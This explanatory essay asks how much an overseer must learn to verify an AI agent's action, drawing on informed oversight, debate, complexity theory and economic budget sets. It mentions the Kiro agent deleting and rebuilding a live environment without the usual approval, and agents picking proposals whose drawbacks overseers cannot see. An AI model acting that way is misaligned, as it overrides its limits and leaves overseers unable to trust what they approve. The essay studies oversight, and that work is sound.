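# How much an overseer must learn to verify that an AI's proposed action is acceptable

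## What an overseer has to learn before approving an action

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by taking actions, such as editing files, sending messages or spending money. People who run such agents often control them by having an overseer approve or reject the actions they propose. The overseer may be a person, a group or a trusted program. It usually has less time than the agent spent on the proposal, and sometimes less skill. So it matters how much the overseer has to learn to decide correctly, and whether that is far less than it takes to produce the action. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have worked on a version of this question in which a slow computer checks the output of a much faster one. Economists have an older version, in which a planner has to confirm that an arrangement suits people whose preferences are known only to themselves.

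Engineers at Stripe, whose code handles well over $1 trillion in payments a year, for example, hand programming jobs to in-house agents called minions. *Minions*, an account on Stripe's engineering blog, explains that the agent works alone on an isolated machine, writes the code, runs automated checks and presents a finished change, which an engineer then reviews. The second part of *Minions* reports that over 1,300 of these changes go into the company's code each week.

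Suppose one such change alters how the software retries a failed card payment. The reviewing engineer sees perhaps forty new lines and a note that the tests passed. She does not know whether the agent understood the request, which other programs among hundreds of millions of lines of code rely on the old timing, or whether some bank will treat a second attempt as a second charge. Stripe has over three million tests and runs a selection of them on each change, which helps with part of this. But a test checks for a failure that somebody thought of, and the agent's machine has no connection to live systems, so its own trials cannot show how a bank will respond. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) lists further ways for a code fix to go wrong: it may break compatibility with older software, open a security hole, remove an unrelated function, or be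 so convoluted that it takes a long time to review.

This kind of ignorance may have contributed to the outages at Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase, which all happened in the same week of November 2026. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked the outages to botched patches, at a time when AI models were finding software flaws faster than staff could repair them. In *A failure of implementation*, Forlini (2026) quotes the software executive Amit Shah on what went wrong: "The person approving the patch sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches." Forlini adds that it remains unclear what information the AI tools gave the approvers, so Shah's explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. Yadav (2026) had already warned in a July opinion piece, *AI-assisted code creates new kinds of risk for payment infrastructure*, that banks can now rewrite payment code faster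 than they can check its reliability.

Sometimes an overseer needs to learn almost nothing. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which draws on Financial Times reporting, describes a 13-hour interruption at Amazon's cloud division in December 2025. Engineers had let the company's Kiro agent make changes without the approval from a second person that Amazon normally required, and the agent chose to delete and rebuild an environment. Amazon disputes that AI was the cause and blames misconfigured access controls. In either case, a reviewer who had read the words "delete and recreate" would probably have stopped the action, whereas the reviewer of a bank patch might have needed to learn how half the bank's systems fit together.

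### What the AI knows and what the overseers want

In 2016, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave an early statement of this problem, which he called the informed oversight problem. An overseer rates each action by how good she expects it to be, and the AI picks actions that she will rate highly. Her rating can reflect only what she knows, but the AI may choose an action using information she lacks.

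*Informed oversight*, a short reference page that lists Christiano's essay as further reading, has a convenient notation for this. An AI called A proposes an action y with true value U(y), and an overseer B gives it the rating B(y). Ideally B(y) is an efficient estimate of U(y) from A's perspective, which means that A, with all its information, has no grounds to expect the rating to err in one direction. As an equation:

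B(y) = E[U(y) | everything A knows]

The equation can fail when the agent knows something the engineer doesn't. Suppose the engineer rates the retry change on the expectation that it will recover $50,000 a year. The agent has read an old incident log and sees a 10 per cent chance that one bank will charge customers twice, at a cost of $2 million. On the agent's information, the change is worth $50,000 minus $200,000, an expected loss of $150,000. The engineer's rating is $200,000 too high even though she reasoned well, and the agent could have predicted that it would be too high. The problem gets worse if the agent drafts a hundred changes and submits the one she will rate highest. Because only the drawbacks she can see lower her rating, this selection favours changes with hidden drawbacks, even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

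The engineer lacked one fact about one bank. That fact reverses the decision, and she could have understood it in seconds had she known to ask for it. Debate is meant to bring out such facts. Two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge with less ability or time, and the system arguing against the retry change has a strong incentive to mention the bank. Interpretability researchers look for the fact in the model's internal computation. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, want to check both whether a model's outputs appear benign and whether the model arrives at them "for the right reason". Both methods address cases where the AI has information about an action's consequences that the overseer lacks.

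Overseers also know things about their own values that the agent does not. Suppose the agent proposes a stricter fraud filter, and everyone agrees on exactly what it will do: stop $3 million of fraud a year and wrongly decline 20,000 honest purchases. The head of fraud prevention may welcome this trade-off while the head of customer support strongly objects to it. More facts about the filter would not settle whether to approve it. The decision depends on how much each manager minds each outcome, which neither the agent nor whoever has to combine their judgements can learn from the code. Bansal and colleagues make a similar distinction among the twelve communication problems they catalogue. Five concern what an agent must convey to its user, three concern what the user must convey to the agent, and the remaining four affect communication in general.

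Budget sets, an idea from economic theory, address the gap about values. The Stanford economist Ilya Segal asked how little people need to reveal about their preferences before anyone can verify that a proposal is the right choice for the group. He showed that, for a large class of rules for making such choices, any verification that reveals no more than necessary gives each person a set of alternatives, called a budget set, and has them confirm that nothing in it is better than the proposal. Prices define such a set for a shopper, who need only confirm that she prefers her basket to anything else she could afford. Segal notes in a survey chapter that personalised prices can describe budget sets more generally.

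Segal assumes that people report their private information sincerely. That may be reasonable for two department heads with a common employer, though even they have reasons to exaggerate, but it would be reckless for an AI system whose own proposal is under review. A method for learning about values therefore cannot simply be reused to learn about consequences, and an overseer may well need both kinds of method for a single decision.

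### Bits, queries and computation

"How much" the overseer must learn is also ambiguous, because learning can be measured in several ways, and a task that requires little by one measure may require a lot by another. For example, a padlock with four dials, each with the digits 0 to 9, has 10,000 combinations. A friend who knows the combination can send it in 14 bits, since 13 bits distinguish only 8,192 possibilities and 14 distinguish 16,384. The recipient can confirm it with one try. A thief without the message may need 10,000 tries. Each try is a query, meaning a test of one combination, so the thief may need many queries but hardly any computation.

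Suppose the owner now engraves a 600-digit number on the lock, the product of two large primes, with a note that the combination is the last four digits of the smaller prime. The thief has received about 2,000 bits that fully determine the combination, so in principle he needs only one try. But no publicly known method would let present-day computers factor a well-chosen number of that size in any practical time. The difficulty is now computational, and he will do better to go back to turning the dials.

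Checking an AI's proposed action can require communication, queries, computation and time. A compliance officer who says yes or no to "Would you accept this retry rule?" answers one query with one bit, but may have spent a week deciding. Segal (2006) allows for this difference in economics, where the relevant measure of communication may be the number of bits or the effort of evaluating preferences. Computation also costs money. Stripe limits its agents to two rounds of the full automated tests per change because each round uses tokens, computing power and time. A proof that an overseer can communicate far fewer bits may therefore be of little use if the overseer is short of queries or time.

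The padlock is a favourable example of checking because verifying a combination takes one try, while finding it takes up to 10,000. Researchers dispute how many real tasks resemble it.

### Certificates and interactive proofs

If the owner of the engraved lock hands over the smaller prime, a laptop can confirm with one division that it goes into the engraved number, and the combination follows. The prime is then a certificate, which is a message that proves a claim once somebody has checked it. The prover is the party that supplies the message and wants the claim believed, and the verifier is the party that checks it with limited time or information. The verifier doesn't have to trust the prover, because a wrong number would fail the division.

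Few proposed actions come with such clear evidence, and a verifier who works from weaker evidence will make mistakes. A false approval lets through an action that fails the overseer's standard, and a false rejection blocks an action that meets it. An overseer can easily eliminate false approvals by refusing everything, or false rejections by approving everything, but not both at once. In the case of the bank patches, refusing whatever one could not follow would have left known security holes open. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff do not always have time to test every update fully, because there are so many and because attackers can exploit the known flaws in the meantime.

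A certificate is a single message, and for some claims nobody knows a short one. An interactive proof replaces the message with a conversation in which the verifier asks questions that the prover cannot predict. Suppose the prover claims that two banknotes differ, although they look identical to the verifier. She shows him both, as note 1 and note 2, takes them behind her back, tosses a coin to choose one, holds it up and asks which it is. If he can see a difference, he answers correctly every time. If the notes are the same, he can only guess, and his chance of answering correctly ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024. The verifier can therefore become confident that the notes differ without learning how, but her confidence depends entirely on the prover not having seen the coin. The formal definition requires an honest prover to convince the verifier of a true claim with high probability, which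 limits false rejections (completeness). It also requires that no prover, however clever or dishonest, can convince her of a false claim except with low probability, which limits false approvals (soundness).

### Good enough, not harmful, best available

The evidence an overseer needs depends on what she means by acceptable. She may mean good enough, which is to say that the action meets a threshold she set beforehand, such as the new retry rule recovering at least 2 per cent of failed payments. In that case she needs evidence only about this one action, and a trial on a sample of recent payments might be enough.

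She may instead mean "not harmful", in which case she has to establish that harm is absent. For the padlock, this is like confirming that no combination beginning with 7 opens it, which takes 1,000 tries by trial alone. Knowing the design can greatly reduce that number. If the lock has exactly one combination, seeing 3816 open it rules out all the others. Similarly, a guarantee that the new code cannot alter customers' balances would rule out harms of that type without a check for each one.

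Without such a guarantee, the overseer has to know which harms to look for. Bansal and colleagues doubt that anyone can always list them. In open-ended settings, they argue, it may be impossible to define harm precisely or enumerate the harmful behaviours, users differ over what counts as harm, and a model's novel solution may contain a harm nobody had considered. A participant in a discussion of the post *No, we're not getting meaningful oversight of AI* on the forum LessWrong makes the stronger claim that, for the most advanced models, nobody can list the failure modes clearly enough for a human watcher to be sure whether a given behaviour qualifies. This is an opinion, but the retry change is a small example that supports it, since few people would think to list a double charge at one particular bank.

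Requiring the best available action is a different standard again, and an action can meet it while doing obvious harm. Steinhauer compares the outages to closing a cracked bridge for repair, which disrupts traffic but is better than a collapse. An overseer who insisted on no harm would refuse the closure, even if it were the best available action. To approve an action as the best available, an overseer needs evidence about the alternatives as well as the proposal. If the retry rule has 20 settings that are each either on or off, it has 1,048,576 versions, too many for an engineer to compare one at a time, and calling one version the best means claiming that none of the others is better. A budget set helps her only if she can confirm for the whole set at once that nothing in it beats the proposal. Whether she can do that without looking at each version depends on how regular her preferences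 are.

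## Whether checking takes less information than generating

An engineer who cannot compare a million versions of a retry rule might let an agent compare them, hoping that its answer will be easy to check. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them, gives her some reason to expect this.

Suppose a courier has a map of 30 towns and wants a round trip that visits every town exactly once, which mathematicians call a Hamiltonian cycle. He can check a proposed trip by looking up 30 roads. Finding one by trying every order could mean checking more than 4 × 10³⁰ possibilities. Better methods need far fewer steps, but on the hardest maps every known method still takes time that grows exponentially with the number of towns.

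The class NP consists of yes-or-no questions like "Does this map have a round trip that visits every city exactly once?" (Such a trip is called a Hamiltonian cycle.) Whenever the answer is yes, there is a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. The class P consists of the questions that a computer can settle in polynomial time without a certificate. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ. If they do, no polynomial-time method finds Hamiltonian cycles, and the same is true of many problems in scheduling, packing and circuit design. This is the basis for the slogan that verification is easier than generation.

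Like the thief with the engraved padlock, the courier already has the information he needs, and a certificate only saves him computation.

### A program that halts

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth objected that this argument nearly assumes its conclusion. NP contains, by definition, only questions whose yes answers are easy to check. He wrote that the belief that P does not equal NP therefore supports only the much less impressive claim that checking is easier than generating among problems where checking is easy.

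His counterexample concerns programs that halt, meaning that they eventually stop. Anyone can write one, since a single instruction to print "hello" is enough. But no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it halts. The proof goes back to Alan Turing. If a perfect checker existed, somebody could write a program D that takes the text of any program and runs the checker to find out whether that program would halt when given its own text. D then runs forever if the checker's answer is yes and stops if it is no. When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so the checker is wrong about at least one program.

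Ordinary tasks vary just as widely. The AI researcher Jason Wei lists some in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. A sudoku takes far longer to solve than to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but finding out whether it benefits people in general would take years. Wei also thinks that a layperson can quickly verify a website like Instagram, which took engineers years to build. But she can verify only what she can see, such as whether photographs load, and not whether strangers can read her private messages.

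Paul Christiano replied to Wentworth in the comments. He thought most people's intuition that checking is easier comes from experience rather than from P and NP. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing it, and investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. He also thought the halting example depended on borderline cases. If someone asked him for a pile of sand more than six inches tall, he could build one of twelve inches. If someone handed him a pile of 6.000001 inches, he would need very precise instruments to judge it, but he could ask for a taller pile instead. Likewise, if someone gave him a program whose halting depends on deep mathematics, he could send it back and ask for one that obviously halts.

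This works well for the retry rule. An agent might write code that keeps charging a card until the bank accepts, and whether that code ever stops depends on the bank. The engineer can send it back and get code that gives up after five tries. Another commenter proposed a stricter filter that accepts only programs without loops or recursive calls. Every program that passes will halt, and checking takes one reading, but the filter rejects most useful software. An overseer who insists on actions that are easy to check accepts more false rejections to avoid false approvals, and how much she loses depends on how many good actions she cannot easily check.

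The overseer often loses little, because whoever builds something to have a certain property usually knows why it has it. For instance, the owner of the engraved padlock knew the prime factors and could hand one over. Several commenters objected to the halting example because the person who wrote the program had offered no reasons for believing that it halts.

Wentworth answered that sending work back helps only when the overseer notices she is unsure. An agent working against her will look for proposals that seem obviously fine but are not. He thought reviewing papers seems easy only because reviewers are allowed to miss errors, and that if the penalty for missing one were death, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano replied that under such a rule nobody would be competent to write papers either, and that delegating work to an AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching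 its errors.

The two disagreed less about software security. Christiano agreed that verifying arbitrary code is much harder than writing secure code, because an attacker can hide a flaw in one place and the defender has to search everywhere. But a flaw is easy to confirm once someone has found it, so one AI can search another's code and the overseer only has to check what it finds. The alignment researcher Jan Leike makes the same argument in his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, where he imagines a model that identifies which line of code goes wrong and on which input.

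Christiano looked at entries to a contest for code that appears innocent but secretly misbehaves, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once somebody pointed them out. Wentworth replied that if there were flaws people could not recognise even when shown them, people would mostly fail to notice examples of those flaws too, and that the unreliability of juries suggests ordinary people often cannot tell which lawyer is right. Christiano has a good answer for software, because someone who claims to have found a security hole can prove it by breaking in, so the judge needn't follow the reasoning.

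However, although a successful break-in proves that a flaw exists, no similar demonstration proves that there are none. One commenter asked Christiano about this. An AI can keep pointing out flaws for the programmers to fix, but this never establishes that the code is safe, which an overseer whose standard is "not harmful" needs to know.

### Easier is not the same as easy

Wentworth returned to the dispute in 2024 in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, where he guessed that most of his disagreements with Christiano about AI come from it. He claimed that if he researched any of the products in his house in depth, such as his keyboard, water bottle or refrigerator, he would usually find faults that he had not noticed and would have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that buyers can't see. He expects people who delegate alignment research to AI systems to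 get work with hidden faults for the same reason.

A commenter who shares much of Christiano's outlook objected that Wentworth had shown only that verification is not easy, whereas the claim was that it is *easier* than generation. A buyer who misses the faults in a refrigerator would have a far harder time building a better one.

The objection is correct but of limited use to an overseer. Comparing checking with generating shows whether delegating a job saves her effort over doing it herself. To approve a particular action, though, she needs to know whether she can check it in the time she has. Reviewing a patch for a bank's software may take a tenth of the work of writing it and still take longer than the reviewer has before attackers exploit the flaw.

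Wentworth also argued that most real questions lie outside NP. Suppose an AI gives him a mathematical proof that a certain refrigerator is the best one for him by his own long-term values. He wrote that he couldn't check the proof, because he doesn't understand his values well enough to tell whether its assumptions about them are correct. Another commenter replied that choosing a refrigerator isn't a problem in the complexity theorist's sense, since nobody can describe a computation that would solve it even with unlimited time. That seems right, and it makes the difficulty worse, because faster computers and better certificates don't help until someone has stated what the certificate should prove.

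### Why many acceptable answers make generation easier

Halting programs are easy to write partly because there are so many of them. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) analyse this with oracles, imaginary devices that perform one task perfectly. A generation oracle takes a question and returns one correct answer. A verification oracle takes a question and a proposed answer and returns whether the answer is correct.

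If a question has exactly one correct answer, anyone with a generation oracle can also verify a proposal by comparing it with the oracle's answer. Someone with only a verification oracle has to test candidates until one passes, and the number of candidates can grow exponentially with the length of the answer. Generation is therefore harder, provided that P and NP differ.

Comparing a proposal with a generated answer doesn't work as a check when several answers are correct. If the task is to name a number with exactly two prime factors, the generation oracle might return 15 when the proposal was 21. Both are correct, so the mismatch doesn't show that the proposal is wrong. Having more correct answers also makes guessing faster. If A of the S possible answers are correct, someone who draws candidates at random and checks each one needs S/A draws on average. For the retry rule with 1,048,576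 versions, that is about a million draws if only one version is the best, but four if a quarter of them are good enough. An overseer who relaxes her standard from "best available" to "good enough" can therefore reduce the draws needed for generation by a factor of hundreds of thousands, but checking a given version for harm stays as hard as it was.

Having many correct answers doesn't by itself make checking hard. Half of all whole numbers are odd, and you can tell whether a number is odd from its last digit. The complexity of the boundary between correct and incorrect answers matters more. Chandak and colleagues illustrate a complicated boundary with graphs, which are sets of dots joined by lines. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the dots of one turns it into the other. Anyone can produce two graphs that are not isomorphic by giving them different numbers of lines, but nobody knows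 a polynomial-time method that can tell whether any given pair is isomorphic. Chandak and colleagues call this problem NP-hard, but nobody has proved that it is. An overseer with a capable prover could still use the banknote test, in which she secretly picks one of the two graphs, scrambles its labels and asks the prover which one it was.

### Counting only the bits

The halting example concerns only computation, but an overseer and an AI also each know things the other doesn't. Communication complexity, which Andrew Yao introduced in 1979, measures how many bits two parties must exchange to answer a question that depends on what both of them know. One party holds an input x, the other holds an input y, and they want to find f(x, y), which is either yes or no. The measure ignores how much computation each party does.

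The deterministic communication complexity, D(f), is the number of bits the parties must exchange to find the answer unaided, using the best fixed procedure, for the worst pair of inputs. The nondeterministic complexity measures what it takes to check an answer. A prover who sees both x and y sends one message to both parties, and each accepts or rejects it after comparing it with their own input. Some message must make both accept if the answer is yes, and no message may do so if the answer is no. N¹(f) is the number of bits this message needs in the worst case, and N⁰(f) is the corresponding number for proving that the answer is no.

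Suppose a company has 1,048,576 (2²⁰) resources, such as files, accounts and servers, so a 20-bit number can name any of them. An AI agent knows which resources its plan touches. The overseer has a private list of forbidden resources, perhaps accounts under a confidential fraud investigation. To prove that the plan breaks the rules, a prover names one forbidden resource that the plan touches. The agent confirms that the plan touches it and the overseer confirms that she has forbidden it, so 20 bits are enough.

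Proving that the plan breaks no rule takes far more information. A case with only two resources, a and b, shows why. In one situation, the plan touches a and the overseer forbids b. In another, the plan touches b and the overseer forbids a. Neither plan breaks a rule. If the prover used the same message for both situations, an agent whose plan touches a would accept it, and so would an overseer who forbids a. They would then both accept the message when the plan touches a and the overseer forbids a, so it would falsely prove that the plan breaks no rule.

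The same argument works for any number of resources. For each set S of resources, consider the situation in which the plan touches exactly the resources in S and the overseer forbids all the others. No rule is broken in any of these 2^1,048,576 situations. Suppose one message served for two of them, with different sets S and T. Some resource r belongs to only one of the sets, say S. An agent whose plan touches S and an overseer who forbids everything outside T would then both accept the message, although the plan touches r and r is forbidden. Each situation therefore needs its own message, and providing that many different messages takes 1,048,576 bits. Complexity theorists call such a collection of situations a fooling set. The prover can meet this bound by sending one bit for each resource to indicate whether the plan touches it.

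Computers can exchange a million bits, or about 131 kilobytes, in well under a second, but a person who took five seconds to consider each resource would need about 61 days without a break. Bala Kalyanasundaram and Georg Schnitger proved that even randomized procedures with a small chance of error need a number of bits proportional to the number of resources.

This parallels Wentworth's halting example, but counts bits of communication instead of computation. Producing a plan that touches nothing forbidden takes no communication, because a plan that does nothing always qualifies, but checking an arbitrary plan takes a million bits. Christiano's reply also applies: the overseer can refuse any plan that touches more than 50 resources, and the agent can use 1,000 bits to list the resources that a smaller plan touches.

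A small forbidden set also reduces the communication needed. If the overseer forbids at most ten resources, she can send their names to the agent in 200 bits and the agent can answer with one bit, but this reveals which accounts are under investigation. If the forbidden set is public, the agent already knows it, so the one-bit answer is enough.

All these figures depend on the agent being honest about its plan. An overseer who distrusts the agent learns nothing from a single bit meaning "no conflict". A list of resources is more useful, because she can run the plan on a machine that opens only what is on the list. The agent then can't use anything it left out. A public rule also helps, because anyone who can see the plan can check it against the rule.

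The gap between 20 bits and a million also explains why Wentworth and Christiano could both find good examples. Christiano's examples involve someone pointing out a flaw, which takes little information, while Wentworth's involve claims that hold for every case. One commenter made a similar distinction about a plan that might contain a hidden message, noting that seeing the whole plan doesn't make it easy to confirm that no message is there. Debate is meant to make this kind of confirmation easier, because the opposing system's failure to point out a flaw becomes evidence that there is none.

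### When both answers have short proofs

In computation, finding an answer may be exponentially harder than checking one. In communication, the gap can be large only if a proof of yes or a proof of no is expensive. Alfred Aho, Jeffrey Ullman and Mihalis Yannakakis proved in 1983 that, up to a constant factor,

D(f) ≤ N⁰(f) × N¹(f)

The argument uses the fact that no pair of inputs can have both a valid proof of yes and a valid proof of no. So for any proof of yes and any proof of no, either no input of the agent's is compatible with both, or no input of the overseer's is. Otherwise, some pair of inputs would have both answers. We say that the two proofs clash on the agent's side in the first case and on the overseer's side in the second.

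The agent and the overseer can use these clashes to find the answer without a prover. They begin with a list of every possible proof of no. If the true answer is yes, some proof of yes fits both their inputs and clashes with every proof on the list, so at least half of the clashes fall on one party's side. That party names the proof of yes, which takes N¹(f) bits, and both cross out the proofs of no that clash with it on that side, removing at least half the list. The list begins with about 2 to the power N⁰(f) entries, so after roughly N⁰(f) rounds it is empty and the answer is yes. If in any round neither party can name a proof that halves the list, the answer is no.

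The theorem is of little use for the company's resources, because 20 times 1,048,576 is about 21 million bits, and the agent could send its whole plan in about one million. It is more useful when both proofs are short. If 20 bits can prove either answer, the parties can find the answer themselves by exchanging on the order of 400 bits.

This limits how much harder generating can be than checking. Suppose the agent and the overseer want to find an acceptable version of the retry rule, which has 20 on-or-off settings. They can ask whether any acceptable version has the first setting on, fix that setting to match the answer, and go on to the next. About 20 such questions produce a complete version. If every question has a short proof, whether the answer is yes or no, then each takes little communication to answer, and so does the whole search. Checking can therefore take much less communication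 than generating only if some of these answers need long proofs. The negative answers are the most likely to need them. For example, "no acceptable version has the first setting on" is a claim about 524,288 versions.

The theorem doesn't cover how the agent and the overseer can describe their knowledge to each other. It assumes that both have unlimited computing power, answer honestly and know their own inputs. A manager who doesn't know how much she minds declined purchases doesn't meet the last condition. Economists have studied how much regular preferences reduce what she must reveal, mainly using budget sets.

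### Gaps measured in language models

Researchers have also measured how well a single language model does at both generating and checking. They measured accuracy rather than bits, and the gaps between the two tasks range from almost nothing to nearly the full accuracy scale.

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) found the largest gap between checking and generating, using Hamiltonian cycles (round trips that visit every point in a graph exactly once). They trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, on 1,000 graphs with ten points each. Each graph came with one valid round trip and one invalid one, and the model learned to score the valid one higher. On 200 new graphs, it ranked the pair correctly 99.3 per cent of the time. When asked to produce a round trip itself, with one attempt per graph, it never produced a valid one, even for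 the graphs it had trained on.

This is surprising because the model's scores came from its own tendency to produce each answer. The score of an answer y to a question x was

r(x, y) = β ln [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here π is the probability that the trained model gives y, π₀ is the probability that it would have done so before training, and β is a fixed number. Raising the score of a valid trip therefore makes the model more likely to produce it. But Razin and colleagues proved that a model can score every valid answer above every invalid one by a margin δ while training raises its chance of producing a valid answer by a factor of at most e^(δ/β). If that factor is 100 and the original chance was one in a billion, a model that checks answers perfectly still has at most a one in ten million chance of producing a valid one.

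The experiment supports the theorem, but it is weaker evidence about P and NP. A graph with ten points has at most 181,440 possible round trips, which an ordinary program can search quickly, so the gap reflects what this model had learned rather than how hard the problem is. Ranking a valid trip above an invalid one is also easier than judging a single trip on its own, as an overseer usually must.

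Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, studied memory instead of search. They invented 150 facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They then trained models from four families, in two sizes each, on ten phrasings of every fact. The models learned to recognise a correct statement before they could supply the answer themselves. When training continued on unrelated facts, their ability to supply answers collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly. When the researchers changed the answer to a fact, the models began to give the new answer but still accepted the old one. An overseer who relies on a model's memory to check claims could therefore accept a claim that is no longer true.

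The researchers then tested commercial models on real facts. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 was right 50 per cent of the time. When shown a score, it accepted correct ones 80 per cent of the time and rejected incorrect ones 88 per cent of the time, averaging 84 per cent. This 34-point gap somewhat overstates the advantage of verification, because random guessing would get half of the yes-or-no questions right but almost none of the scores. On a scale where guessing earns 0 and perfect accuracy earns 100, the model's verification score is 68, and the gap is about 18 points.

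How well a model rejects wrong answers also depends on which wrong answers it sees. Davidson and colleagues asked models whether a given song had held a given position in the American charts in a given week. The models were worse at rejecting a song that had held that position a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. No opponent chose these wrong answers. An agent trying to get a false claim approved would choose the near misses, as Wentworth feared, so the 88 per cent is probably too optimistic for that case. More reasoning left overall accuracy about the same and made OpenAI's models more inclined to accept statements, whether correct or not.

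The gap between checking and generating almost disappears on examination questions. Chandak and colleagues tested models of several sizes on MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, and on hard competition problems from MATH. Picking the right answer from a list was much easier than producing it, but judging answers one at a time was about as hard as producing them, and the smaller models were worse at judging. This is partly due to the scoring, which gave a model credit for a question only if it accepted the correct option and rejected every other. On an MMLU-Pro question with ten options, a model that judged each option correctly 95 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would get all ten right only about 60 per cent of the time.

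## What economic theory says must be revealed to verify a choice

Economists came to the problem of verifying choices through an argument about central planning. In a 1945 article, Friedrich Hayek pointed out that nobody has all the knowledge needed to run an economy. Each person knows a little about what he called the "particular circumstances of time and place", and Hayek did not believe that people could pass all of this to a central board to issue orders. He thought that the people who have the knowledge should make the decisions, and that prices could coordinate them. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers use less without needing to know why.

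A price is a very short message, but Hayek did not prove that nothing shorter would work. The standard results on markets, the two welfare theorems, don't settle the question either. According to the first, if everybody has the best basket they can afford at common prices, the allocation is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other feasible allocation would make everybody better off. Prices are therefore enough to verify efficiency. According to the second, someone who knew everybody's preferences could calculate prices that support a given efficient allocation. But Segal (2007) points out in *The communication requirements of social choice rules and supporting budget sets* that someone who knew all that could impose the allocation directly, without using prices.

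In the 1970s, Leonid Hurwicz, Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter worked out how many numbers a message must contain to verify that an allocation is efficient. They studied economies with divisible goods and convex preferences. Someone with convex preferences who likes ten loaves as much as ten litres of milk will like five of each at least as much. They showed that, in these economies, no mechanism that meets a continuity condition can verify efficiency with fewer numbers than market prices require. In 1982, James Jordan showed that the market is the only mechanism achieving this minimum that leaves nobody worse off than they started.

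Suppose 100 people trade ten goods, and everyone knows what each person starts with. Only relative prices matter, so one good can serve as the unit, which leaves nine prices to announce. A basket contains ten quantities, but it has to cost exactly what its owner's starting goods are worth, so nine quantities and the prices determine the tenth. The last person gets whatever the other 99 leave. With N people and L goods, the message therefore contains

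(L − 1) + (N − 1)(L − 1) = N(L − 1)

numbers, which is 900 in this case. A mechanism that can verify every efficient allocation, whatever people started with, can't use the starting goods to work out the tenth quantity, and needs 999. By comparison, a full description of even one person's preferences over ten divisible goods would generally take infinitely many numbers.

The continuity condition stops a sender from packing two real numbers into one by alternating their digits, which would make a mechanism appear to use half as many numbers as it does. It rules this out because a tiny error in the packed number can completely change what the receiver unpacks. The condition also excludes messages about indivisible things, such as which of ten software versions to install, because no gradual path leads from one version to the next. Segal replaced it with a measure of distance based on meaning,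 in which two messages are close only if people would accept them in similar circumstances. This let him treat markets and yes-or-no decisions with the same theory.

### A proposer who knows everything

Segal's model has a group of people, a set of alternatives and a choice rule. Each person knows only her own preferences. The rule determines which alternatives are acceptable for each combination of preferences. An imaginary proposer, who knows everyone's preferences, picks an acceptable alternative x and announces it together with a message. Each person accepts or rejects the message based on her own preferences. If everyone accepts, this must prove that x is acceptable to an outsider who doesn't know anyone's preferences, so x must be acceptable under every combination of preferences that would lead everyone to accept that message. This is the nondeterministic communication described in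 the previous section, with many possible outcomes instead of a yes or a no.

Segal's survey chapter, *Communication in Economic Mechanisms*, gives a small example. One object should go to whichever of two people values it more, and each values it at 0, 1, 2 or 3. Suppose the first person's value is 1 and the second person's is 3. The proposer could announce both values. Only people with exactly those values would accept, so this proves that the object should go to the second person, but it also reveals both values. The proposer could instead announce a price of 1. The second person accepts if the object is worth at least 1 to him, and the first accepts if it is worth at most 1 to her. Both would accept for six of the 16 possible pairs of values, and giving the object to the second person is right for all six, so the price proves the choice is right without revealing the exact values.

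One message is less informative than another if people would accept it in all the same situations and in some others. A message is *minimally informative* if it proves that x is acceptable and any less informative message would not. The price of 1 is minimally informative. If the first person also accepted it when she valued the object at 2, both people would accept it when the second person valued the object at only 1, and the object would go to the wrong person. In this example, the minimally informative messages are exactly the four prices from 0 to 3. All four are necessary because, when both people value the object at p, only a price of p works. Verifying the right owner therefore takes two bits.

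### Why budget sets are often unavoidable

For decisions that don't involve prices, the proposer can give each person a set of alternatives, called a budget set. Each person accepts x if nothing in her set is strictly better. If everyone accepts, x and the sets together form a *budget equilibrium*. Accepting x against a larger set reveals more. For example, confirming that a fraud filter is at least as good as nine rivals reveals more than confirming that it is at least as good as two. The sets should therefore be just large enough to prove that x is acceptable.

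Budget sets can do this for some choice rules and not for others. Write L(x, Rᵢ) for the alternatives that person i ranks no higher than x when her preferences are Rᵢ. Suppose the rule accepts x, and then people's preferences change, but nobody comes to prefer anything to x that she didn't prefer to it before. Under a *monotonic* rule, a condition due to the economist Eric Maskin, x is still acceptable:

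if x ∈ F(R) and L(x, Rᵢ) ⊆ L(x, R′ᵢ) for every i, then x ∈ F(R′)

The choice rule F gives the set F(R) of acceptable alternatives when everyone's preferences are R. Segal proved in Theorem 1, as other economists had in similar forms, that budget sets can verify every acceptable alternative if and only if F is monotonic. The largest budget set from which person i would be willing to choose x is L(x, Rᵢ), the set of alternatives she ranks no higher than x. No other such budget set reveals more about how she ranks x. But she would also be willing to choose x from it under any preferences R′ᵢ that rank all those alternatives no higher than x. The budget sets therefore prove that x is acceptable only if F(R′) also contains x whenever everyone's preferences R′ meet this condition, which is what monotonicity requires.

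A rule that gives the object to the person who values it *less* fails this test. If the recipient's value rises above the other person's, he becomes the wrong recipient, yet he is more willing to accept the object than before. Equal sharing of the benefit also fails. Suppose the recipient must pay the other person half of what he himself thinks the object is worth. If it becomes worth more to him, he should pay more, but he will still be willing to take the object at the old price. An overseer who wants to verify that two departments gain equally from a proposal therefore can't do it by asking each whether it would prefer something else.

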